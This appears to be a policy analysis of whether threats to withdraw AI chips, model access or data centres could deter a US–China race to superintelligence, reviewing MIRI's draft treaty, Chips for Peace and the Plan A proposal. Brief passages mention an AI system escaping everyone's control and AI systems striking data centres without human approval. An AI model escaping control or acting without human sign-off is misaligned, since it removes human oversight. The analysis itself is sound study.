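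The greatest difficulty is the number of things that must go right. Suppose an attacker has to destroy 200 launchers and has an independent 99% chance of destroying each one. The chance of destroying all 200 is only 13%. At 99.9% per launcher, it rises to 82%, which still leaves almost one chance in five that at least one launcher survives to attack a city.

Fearon compares a war between states without nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side tends to win. He compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war. A weaker state can win the auction if it cares more about the outcome. On this account, a leader in AI could not conquer China or Russia, but it might still get its way on many matters they cared less about. Winning the race would therefore be worth something even without domination.

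Rendall and colleagues object that superintelligence is not necessarily improbable, even if it is hard to imagine. This is a fair criticism of any argument that takes today's engineering limits as fixed. Fearon's case seems strong for the first years after AGI, when its owner would mostly have today's factories and sensors, and weaker for a system developed after many more years of research. Both sides agree that governments that fear a disarming strike may act rashly in a crisis, whether or not the strike would work.

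Followers may also stay too close for anyone to dominate them. *Against racing to AGI* gives several reasons for this besides the theft of a winner's model. If further scaling brings diminishing returns, pushing the frontier forward costs more than catching up. A follower can also use distillation, which means training its own model on the answers of a better one. Anthropic's complaints support this point. The company says Chinese laboratories opened thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect answers from American models and came close to the frontier at a fraction of the cost.

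A provider can end model access overnight, but a recipient that has already collected enough answers to train its own model, a practice called distillation, keeps much of the benefit. Providers could limit this by watching for unusual patterns of use. Anthropic thinks the United States could open up a lead of one to two years by stopping distillation and closing off smuggled and rented chips. How closely followers trail therefore depends partly on policy, and a leader that stopped selling access might pull further ahead than the present gap suggests.

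Slow adoption is another obstacle. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, who studied earlier general-purpose technologies and think a state is rather unlikely to quickly turn AI advances into military dominance. Military strength depends on large numbers of weapons, and progress in robotics has been comparatively slow. Fearon adds that even a brilliant design for a drone swarm needs factories, production lines and thousands of decisions by people who disagree with each other.

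Anthropic takes the opposite view, that a government could field a new AI capability within weeks. Its best example is software. With early access to its Mythos Preview model, the makers of the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025. An attacker with a similar lead could find such bugs first. So an advantage in cyberattacks would probably arrive long before one in drones or missile defence. A state could use it to do a great deal of damage, but hardly to occupy a country.

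An intelligence explosion would also leave AI's makers less time to check that it does what they want, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that nobody holds a decisive advantage if the winning system escapes everyone's control. This argument, like a similar one by Katzke and Futerman, will restrain only governments that believe it. Trump's remarks suggest that he does not think the technology is dangerous or, perhaps, as powerful as the argument assumes.

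### When it might happen

Forecasts of timing differ by about 20 years, partly because they describe different events.

| Who | Year of forecast | Event | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,778 AI experts in a survey | 2023 | AI outperforms people on nearly all tasks | Even odds by 2047 |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | 2025 | Human-level AI | 2028 to 2030 |
| Miles Brundage | 2025 | AI does most economically valuable computer work | 2027 |
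| Anthropic | 2026 | Transformative AI | By 2028 |

The survey covers the broadest group of people but is three years old, and Rendall and colleagues say that estimates have since fallen quickly. Many people now expect AGI within a decade, and a few think it has already arrived. The heads of AI companies know more than most about unreleased systems, but their predictions also help them raise money. Brundage forecasts a narrower achievement than the others do, since AI could do most computer work without yet being able to run a factory.

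The survey respondents disagreed less about what would happen after AI outperformed people on most tasks. More than half gave at least even odds that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of that point. Even a government that doesn't expect AI to get there until 2047 might therefore expect the change to be sudden.

The gap between 2028 and 2047 matters a great deal for revocation, because a state that expects AGI in 2028 has only about two years of benefits to lose. Trump and Xi gave no dates in the statements above, so outsiders have to guess which forecast, if any, they accept. Two governments could sign the same agreement while expecting AGI at very different times, and the one that expected it sooner would be the first to find the benefits too small to justify restraint.

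### What war games can add

War games let researchers watch people make decisions as though transformative AI were close. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, held over four years, in which players act as governments and companies while AI grows steadily more powerful. The facilitators often saw races destabilise the game. Players repeatedly reached international agreements, but making them robust was a recurring problem.

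The game can illustrate how a race might unfold, but it cannot show whether the threat of losing chips or model access restrains anyone, because it does not compare otherwise identical teams with and without that threat. Testing this would take many more sessions. If 60% of teams raced without the threat and 40% raced with it, researchers would need about 97 teams in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

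Even a large experiment would have weaknesses. Players lose nothing real when they lose the game, and volunteers haven't spent their careers in the political system of the leaders they play. An American playing Xi would mostly show how Americans think Xi behaves. The results would be more useful for comparing versions of an agreement, such as one with chips and one with hosted models, than for predicting how often China would race.

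### How far to trust the statements

Companies and officials can gain by exaggerating a race. *Against racing to AGI* notes that OpenAI opposed some regulation, including rules on training with copyrighted material, arguing that it would hurt America's chances against China. Rendall and colleagues compare such lobbying with earlier cases in which groups with privileged information and an interest in competitive policies inflated foreign threats. They accept that some people who talk about a race believe in it. It is hard to tell from public statements which companies are sincere, because the others would say much the same things.

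A government that is racing can gain by hiding it. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 30% chance that a state is secretly racing. A racing state would deny it 90% of the time, and a state that is not racing would always deny it. A denial should then lower the observer's estimate only to about 28%. Outsiders can therefore learn little about a secret programme from Xi's speeches on human control, although they may learn something about what the party fears.

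Leaders' actions are better evidence of their views than their speeches, because acting requires more sacrifice. Warning signs that a state is racing for decisive advantage would include limits on foreign travel for AI researchers, a sudden end to publication, and the transfer of chips from commercial services to one large project. While Trump was calling the danger a hoax, his administration was running what the Center for American Progress describes as a secret licensing system for frontier models. Officials evidently took some risks more seriously than the president's posts implied.

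Beliefs can also change faster than an agreement can. Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they see concrete evidence of it. Sarah Kreps, in her chapter of Kreps and colleagues, thinks the main danger lies in this ambiguous period, when states know too little about each other's progress and may miscalculate. A spectacular result could end the complacency within weeks. The hacking incidents in July had a similar effect, helping to persuade the heads of several American companies by September to favour a slowdown, but the next surprise could push governments away from a slowdown.

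In the earlier worked example, the threat of revocation deterred a state that shared Fearon's doubts about the prize, but not one that expected much more from winning. A breakthrough could remove those doubts while the benefits on offer stayed the same. The provider would probably have seen the breakthrough too. It would then have more reason to keep its own lead, and the recipient would know this when deciding whether to keep trusting the agreement.

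## What treaty designers rely on

Published plans for AI agreements record expert judgement on whether the loss of benefits would be enough to keep a state from breaking one. This is weak evidence, because no government has tried any of the plans and the experts disagree about how dangerous AI is. But plans meant to stop a close rival from racing rely much less on benefits than plans written mainly for other states.

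### Benefits for states that cannot win

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes an AI agreement led by the United States and its democratic allies. Members would regulate their own frontier AI companies and together keep high-risk AI away from non-members. They would also share the gains from safe systems, especially with members in the Global South, to compensate for these restrictions.

Recipients could choose among cash, subsidised access to leading models, help adapting them, reserved computing capacity and support for local expertise. A member that broke the rules could be expelled and lose access to frontier chips and models. O'Keefe thinks the agreement depends on this power to expel members. In 2024 the United States and its allies contributed more than 90% of the value of the chip supply chain, so an expelled state would have had few other places to buy chips.

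The threat of losing AI benefits does not need to be very strong under *Chips for Peace*. Members would have to apply safety standards to their companies, which is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up a race, and most of the states that would receive benefits have no chance of winning one. O'Keefe is less confident about governments that treat frontier AI as a matter of national security, because they may regulate their leading companies leniently or build the systems themselves. A Chinese chip industry outside the agreement would also seriously weaken the plan.

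O'Keefe warns that a recipient could defect and keep the compute and model weights shared with it. The benefits therefore have to be valuable to a member but worth little to a state that leaves. Reserved capacity in somebody else's data centre nearly meets this condition, but help in building a domestic AI industry does not. Many recipients would probably prefer that help, however, and O'Keefe wants them to take the lead in deciding what they receive.

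Dario Amodei had a more ambitious idea, that AI benefits might win over the democracies' worst adversaries. His October 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace", which Corr (2025) quotes at length in *Amodei’s AI Plan To Democratize China*, describes a coalition of democracies that would first secure a clear lead by controlling the supply chain, scaling up quickly and denying authoritarian states chips and chipmaking equipment. The coalition would use AI to gain military superiority and offer AI's benefits to countries that supported its strategy for promoting democracy. As more countries joined, the adversaries would become isolated and eventually find themselves "better off taking the same bargain as the rest of the world". They would stop competing with the democracies in order to receive the benefits and avoid fighting a stronger enemy.

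This plan uses the benefits to attract undecided countries and relies mainly on the coalition's superior strength to deter a rival. In the earlier worked example, a rival with a 50% chance of winning would comply only if it valued its position under the agreement at more than 123. If the coalition's lead cut that chance to 20%, the rival would comply if it valued its position at more than about 47.

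But superior strength also lowers the value of complying, because a rival that complies must live with a coalition that could defeat it. Corr's version of the bargain would lower that value further. China would receive AI goods and services only if it ended its aggression against Taiwan, Japan and India and in the South China Sea. The democracies would then use AI to break through Chinese censorship so that citizens could organise for democratic reform. A ruling party that accepted these benefits would risk losing power, so the threat of withdrawing them would do little to deter it.

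The plan also gives a rival a reason to hurry. The bargain becomes attractive only after the coalition has pulled ahead, so a rival that takes the plan seriously can see its chances shrinking, as Japan's leaders did in 1941. In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, the physicist Max Tegmark calls the strategy fundamentally flawed and against American security interests, whatever one's geopolitical preferences.

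### Chips for members, force against the rest

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that sees superintelligence as a threat to human survival, wants states to stop working towards it until they can do so safely. Its draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would have the United States and China lead a worldwide ban on training runs above 10^24 operations, a little below the scale of near-frontier models in August 2025. Clusters with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, about $500,000 worth in 2025, would have to be in declared sites that inspectors could monitor. The treaty would also restrict research that makes AI more capable.

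Treaty members could normally buy AI chips and non-members could not, which MIRI describes as a positive incentive to join. But for a state that already has chips, most of the incentive is permission to keep using them without being sanctioned or attacked, so the benefit is hard to separate from the threat.

MIRI's proposed treaty would limit what a state can gain by joining and then withdrawing. Chip sales between members would normally be approved, because chips last only a few years. Sales of chipmaking equipment would need the agreement of both the United States and China, because a state could otherwise join, build a chip industry, withdraw and keep producing chips for many years. However, chips that last a few years may still be enough for a state to win a short race.

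A member suspected of cheating would have 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself. The treaty's Executive Council, initially the United States and China, could then call an inspection with access within 24 hours. If it found a violation, it could call for sanctions or make the offender give up hardware. As a last resort, members could sabotage, seize or bomb the offender's facilities.

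This procedure is weakest between the two leading states, the United States and China. The council acts by consensus, so either could block an inspection on its own territory. Any member may still act on its own evidence, and the council reviews the action afterwards. The two states would therefore depend on what each was willing to do alone, from trade restrictions up to an attack.

The limits on force should help reassure a frightened rival. A state that attacks must announce its conditions for stopping and stop once the dangerous work has ended, and it may not use the attack to take territory or change a government. In 1941, by contrast, Washington attached much wider demands to restoring Japan's oil supply.

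Under MIRI's draft treaty, a member that wants to leave has to give a year's notice and, during that year, remove or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment. MIRI concedes that such barriers are hard to make effective, since sanctions did not stop North Korea after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. MIRI also lists two options that it leaves out of the draft: kill switches that would let the United States and China shut off each other's data centres, and chips that would stop working unless several members renewed their licences.

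MIRI ultimately hopes that leaders will come to share its fear. It expects most states to join a treaty once they understand the danger, and it wants force available against any that still think a reckless project would help them. Benefits such as access to AI infrastructure could encourage other states to join, but MIRI does not expect them to hold back a determined racer.

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang think states may restrain each other without such a treaty, through what they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. A state that saw a rival seeking dominance would sabotage the rival's AI projects, perhaps first with cyberattacks and then with strikes on data centres. No state could then expect to achieve dominance. This is deterrence by denial, and it applies even to the leading state, which no provider can cut off. They think the arrangement could be stable, but states would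 have to maintain it by telling each other in advance how they would escalate, keeping data centres far from cities and letting rivals see some of what happens inside the centres.

Withdrawing AI benefits could serve as an early warning, but it would not stop a domestic training run. Sabotage might stop one, but attacking another state's data centres could start a war. Ending a supply contract is usually less dangerous.

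### Plan A and its critics

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, describes a deal between the United States and China that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group calls it Plan A and presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. Both countries keep building data centres but pause the software progress that could set off an intelligence explosion. Companies must publish their algorithms, so everyone can see what the others are doing.

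Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* says China might agree to a deal because it is losing the race and an enforced tie would suit it. Neither government trusts the other, so the deal has to work even if each expects the other to cheat whenever it can.

Each country would therefore put its data centres where the other could easily destroy them. The United States would build in Mongolia and China in Canada, and the chips would need encrypted "continue" messages from the rival to keep running. If China caught the United States breaking the deal, it would stop the messages and destroy the American data centres. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote Plan A, building in third countries should let a rival destroy the data centres without bloodshed or a world war.

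Disabling installed chips is the fastest and most complete form of revocation, because the other side could do it about as quickly as a provider can shut off a hosted model.

The research group Forethought is sympathetic to the plan but doubts that the threat would hold. Its *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* is named for the computing power that accumulates during the pause, which grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and roughly another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster, so one that would have taken a year without the deal would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

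A rival that took several days to detect a breach could easily be too late to respond. The cheating state could use that time to copy its model weights and methods elsewhere, disable the shutdown mechanism in its chips or prepare troops to defend its data centres. To slow such a defence, Forethought suggests keeping each country's armed forces away from its own data centres.

Forethought's main concern is whether the other side would carry out the threat. If the United States cheated and China destroyed American data centres, the United States would destroy China's, and both economies would lose machines they depend on. Both would keep them if China joined the race instead. China would also have to destroy American chip factories and robots to prevent quick rebuilding, and American retaliation would then ruin most of the physical economy on both sides. Nvidia's lobbying got chip controls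 loosened when far less was at stake.

Nuclear deterrence is a misleading comparison. Fear of retaliation keeps a state from launching a nuclear first strike, but under Plan A the same fear discourages a state from punishing a breach, which protects the violator.

Forethought's figures also suggest that the threat is less believable against the United States than against China. Each country would keep some compute in storage that its rival couldn't destroy, in proportion to what it had before the deal. In 2040 China would have more than half as much compute as the United States before the mutual destruction, but only a tenth as much after it. China would therefore fall much further behind by punishing American cheating, while the United States would gain ground by punishing China's.

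*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique on LessWrong, objects that the plan has no agreed steps between a complaint and total destruction. In the scenario, a dispute over a risky training method ends with the American president and Xi bargaining, threatening and yelling at each other. Governments might hesitate to sign a deal that left them to settle every dispute that way. One of the plan's authors replied that even this loose arrangement would be better than what exists now, and welcomed proposals for a better procedure.

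The critique adds that radar can show a missile launch, but experts might disagree about whether a dangerous AI project had begun. A government could also trigger the destruction for unrelated reasons, for example because its own economy depended less on AI chips than its rival's did. China may also see no need for such an invasive deal. It is perhaps eight months behind in AI, but it leads in batteries, robots and electricity. The same author answered that the side falling behind will generally want a deal more, so the United States might become more interested in one if China caught up.

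### Whether a milder threat is more believable

Withdrawing ordinary benefits costs the provider much less than the destruction in Plan A, but it also does much less to stop a breakout.

| Penalty | What the cheat can still use | Cost to the punisher | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspend hosted models | Its own models and chips | Lost sales | Within hours |
| Stop chip sales | Every chip it already has | Lost sales, perhaps retaliation | Within days or weeks |
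| Withhold "continue" messages | Hidden or altered chips | Its own chips, if the cheat retaliates | Quickly |
| Destroy data centres | Copied models and stored chips | Its own data centres | Only by rebuilding |
| Destroy chip factories and robots | Copied models and stored chips | Most of its physical economy | Only by rebuilding |

Late detection undermines all of these penalties, but a provider can act on weaker evidence when the penalty does it little harm and is easy to undo. Suppose suspending model access would do the provider 2 units of harm and bring 10 units of benefit if the suspicion were right. The provider should act once it is 20% sure. If destroying data centres would do 150 units of harm and bring 200 units of benefit against a real breach, it should wait until it is 75% sure, and by then the breakout may have succeeded.

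A provider can impose a mild penalty quickly, but it may take effect slowly. In a two-week breakout of the kind Forethought fears could happen in 2033, stopping chip sales would make no difference unless the racing state still needed the next delivery.

The main argument for mild penalties is that others will believe them. Suppose a state expects to gain 10 by racing and is sure to be caught. The threat of losing benefits worth 16 deters it if it sees more than about a 63% chance that the provider will follow through. That much confidence is plausible when following through costs the provider only some sales, though pressure from exporters can weaken even this threat.

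Even a certain penalty will not deter a state if it is smaller than the gain from racing. If racing is worth 39, as in the worked example, a certain loss of 16 is not enough, but a threat to destroy an economy worth 1,000 would need only about a 4% chance of being carried out. Forethought's doubts about follow-through may therefore matter less than they first appear to, because an unlikely punishment can still be more than 4% likely. They matter more if the cheating state expects to win before the punishment arrives.

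The severe threat is also dangerous to the states that rely on it. If accident or misjudgement had a 1% chance of triggering the destruction each year, each state's expected loss would be 10 a year, more than twice the yearly benefits of 4 in the worked example. Forethought suggests that, as compute grows, highly reliable AI systems could bomb data centres after a violation without waiting for human approval. This would make punishment more certain but remove the people who might recognise a false alarm.

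Governments could use milder penalties before destruction. They could first suspend model access, then suspend chip sales, and then withhold the "continue" messages for a tenth of the cheating state's chips for a week. The cheating state might retaliate in kind, but both economies could recover. These steps would partly fill the gap that the LessWrong critique finds in Plan A.

But a gradual response takes time. Under MIRI's draft, inspectors might not enter a suspected site until six days after a complaint. That is nearly half of the two-week breakout Forethought describes for 2033, and far too slow for the one it describes for 2040.

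Forethought leans towards an alternative that would avoid this acceleration, in which governments would ban new data centres and chip factories and let AI improve slowly through better software. New software is more likely than new hardware to leak to secret projects, and Forethought accepts that progress through more compute is probably safer in itself, since developers could use larger models whose reasoning people can read. But governments could add data centres later if the software route proved worse, whereas they would be very reluctant to destroy existing ones. Gan's model also supports limiting compute, since growing compute eventually makes a pause unworkable. Holding compute down would leave more time for warnings, inspections and the loss of foreign supply to affect a state before its breakout succeeded.
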